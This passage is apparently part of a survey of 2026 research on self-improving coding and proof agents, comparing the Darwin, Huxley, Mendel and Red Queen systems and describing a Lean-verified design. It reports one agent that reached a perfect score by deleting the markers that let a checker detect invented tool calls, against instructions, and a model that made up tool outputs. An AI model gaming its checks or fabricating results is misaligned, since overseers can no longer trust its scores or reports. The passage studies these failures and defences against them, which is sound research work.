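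The SWE-bench differences are hard to judge because the researchers report repeat runs only for Polyglot. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap there is probably more than luck.

Edits often left agents unable to edit code. In the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still do so, and in two of the reduced versions only 32.5% could. Far fewer would still work if their code were overwritten with random bits, but an agent that edited its only copy would probably have stopped working within a few rounds.

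### An agent that disabled the detector

A separate experiment shows the risk of letting the agent edit the code that produces the evidence. With very long inputs, the Claude model sometimes reported running a tool it hadn't run and made up the output. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set up a new search that rewarded agents for preventing this.

The agent's code added special markers whenever a tool really ran, so if the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. While editing themselves, the agents couldn't see the functions that checked for this.

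One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The checker then found no imitation markers, although the model could still invent tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the text. A rule that kept whichever agent scored highest would have kept the agent that cheated.

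This kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the checking functions. Hiding the functions reduced it, as Moser and colleagues' discussion of secret gates would suggest, but did not protect the markers.

The researchers inspected logs and code from the main experiments and found no sign of agents memorising answers. Memorisation was possible because the model that wrote the feature requests could see the private tests for failed tasks. But the gains on other benchmarks make wholesale memorisation unlikely.

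### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still be a poor starting point for further edits. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do. Their system therefore chooses which agent to edit next by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants.

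Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent is tested on 60 tasks. A solves 30, but its children solve only 12 each, so together the three solve 54 of 180, or 30%. B solves 24, but its children solve 30 and 33, for a pooled rate of 48%. The Darwin system looks at each agent's own score and number of children, whereas the Huxley system uses the pooled rate and so favours B. The Huxley system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a child that keeps failing.

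The Huxley system's best agent solved 56.67% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Of the Darwin system and the *Self-Improving Coding Agent*, a 2025 system that always edits its best version, one solved 50% and the other 53.33%. The Huxley system also used 2.38 times less processor time, which is a more convincing result than its lead of four tasks over one system and two over the other.

With samples this small, the best score in a large archive is likely to be partly luck. If 80 agents each had a 40% chance of solving any task, the best would probably score around 55% on 60 tasks. The Darwin results on Polyglot may show some of this effect. The best evolved agent scored 38.0% on the subset but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about the same on both.

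The Huxley system reduces the problem by choosing its final agent according to a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, which rises as evidence accumulates. If the estimate is the 5th percentile of the plausible rates, an agent that has solved 9 of 10 tasks has an estimate of about 64%, and one that has solved 80 of 100 has an estimate of about 73%.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem linking their system to the Gödel machine. If one knew the expected score of each agent's best descendant, one could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. These assumptions remove much of what makes the original problem hard. The real system also can only estimate this expected score from past tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

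*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this search but changes the evidence given to the editor before each edit. The earlier systems usually give it one failed attempt. The Mendel system can also give it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or attempts at the same task by agents from two branches, so that one agent can borrow a method from the other.

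With the same model and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, the results were:

| Benchmark subset | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The Polyglot gain is large, and removing either new kind of comparison brought the final score below 80%. On SWE-bench, the two systems differ by only three tasks. Scores also depend heavily on the model. The unedited agent already did better on Polyglot than the Darwin system had after 80 rounds with older models, though the starting scaffolds may also differ.

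Gains on one benchmark didn't always carry over to another. The scaffold that the Huxley system evolved on Polyglot solved 13.3% of a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, while the original scaffold solved 16.7%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The Mendel scaffold solved 26.7%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches and that better evidence doesn't guarantee a correct edit.

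### When the evaluator can change too

Even AI systems that rewrite their own code leave much of the process unchanged. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents also make the procedure that produces edits editable. The test for which edits to keep usually stays fixed, which is a problem for work such as writing a scientific paper, where no program can check whether the result is good.

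*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The search runs in stages, and one unchanging evaluator scores all the work within each stage. At the end of the stage, candidate replacements are tested against it on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged or that have objective answers. A candidate replaces the evaluator only if it does better, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old one. The system cannot change the program that runs the scoring and the search.

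These systems test new code on a fixed, finite sample of cases. Milawa's new proof checkers also had to meet a fixed standard, but that standard was a proof about everything the checker could accept.

On DeepSWE, a demanding set of programming tasks, the evolved coder solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. On Polyglot, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%. In both cases, the evolving evaluator still used the executable tests but added a code reviewer's opinion.

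The results for writing are harder to interpret. Automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator writer. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the evolved writer ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. For mathematical proofs, the evolved system scored 4.33 out of 7, while a human-designed prover scored 4.07. That lead disappeared without the evolved grader on the panel, when the evolved system scored 4.03 and the human-designed prover scored 4.08.

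The evaluators were also biased. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. Equal rates are right only if the papers are equally good, and a reviewer rewarded for rejecting AI-written papers may reject good ones too.

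### Do the results bear on the theorems?

These systems have made useful edits without proving anything about them, which is good evidence against the idea that a program must understand all the consequences of an edit before it can improve itself. The theorem of Moser and colleagues rules out a gate that always answers and is right about every possible candidate. The Darwin system's gate is not of that kind, since it often accepts worse agents. Even a million successful edits in a row would be consistent with the theorem, because it doesn't limit how often an imperfect gate succeeds on the candidates it receives.

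The theorem also doesn't explain why these searches slow down. The tests have time limits, so anyone can find out whether an agent solves a particular task on a particular run by waiting. So far, the obstacles have been tests that reward the wrong thing or cover too few cases, the cost of running the tests, and parts of the system that the agent can't edit.

The successes also fall well short of a guarantee. An agent that fails 5% of the time would still solve 60 out of 60 tasks about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need to see about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and future tasks would have to resemble the tested ones. Even then, the tests would cover only finitely many inputs.

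### Lean as a judge the agent can't edit

Mathematical proof suits this kind of search unusually well because a small fixed program can check each answer completely. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built agents that write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. The agents can rewrite their prompts, their tools, their methods of searching for proofs, and the code that produces further edits. Everything that determines the score is in a separate program that the agents can't change.

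When an agent returns a proof, this program ignores the agent's report and rechecks the proof in Lean against the original statement. It rejects placeholders for missing proof steps and commands that could substitute a different theorem. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and reverts or rejects any attempt to tamper with the checker. Removing the evidence of failure, which worked in the Darwin experiment, would not help an agent here because it gets credit only for a valid proof.

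The problems get harder as the agents improve. Once every agent in a generation has solved a problem, the program may retire it and add a new one. The new problem is harder if the leading agent has solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level. Otherwise, it has the same difficulty.

The first agent made a single attempt at each proof and solved 12.7% of 244 problems that the search never used. After 15 generations, the best evolved agent solved 45.1%. A search with a fixed set of problems reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues tested eight agents from the first search and only two from the second, which gave the first search more chances at a high score, but that is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system, has solved 99.2% on the same benchmark, so evolving a method from scratch was far from the best way to get a strong prover.

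Progress was also erratic. An agent from generation 2 solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, while one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, slightly fewer than the original. The program chose agents by their scores on the current training problems, which sometimes didn't predict how well they would do on other problems. Lean can ensure that each accepted proof is correct, however the agent has rewritten itself, but testing is still needed to tell whether the new agent will find more proofs than the old one.

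### Editing weights and building the next model

All of these agents edit scaffolding and leave the language model's weights alone. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues describe systems that change weights, such as GENOME, which applies evolutionary search to small sets of added parameters. A programmer can usually tell what a line of Python does but rarely what a single weight does, so the effect of changing weights is harder to predict. Testing a change to the weights can also require an expensive training run.

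Changing a model's weights can also gradually degrade it. If each generation of a model trains on the output of the last, errors can build up and unusual kinds of data can disappear, a process called model collapse. Zhang and colleagues note that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make correct answers worse. A self-editing system that relied only on its own judgment to decide which changes to keep would have both problems.

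Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually rewrite the script that trains its model. They left this out because training is expensive.

AI can speed up AI development without editing itself. A company's current model can write code and run experiments while engineers train the next one. The current model's weights stay the same, and people can decide what goes into the new model and whether to release it. If this help doubled the pace of research, a year's progress would take six months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of research at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.
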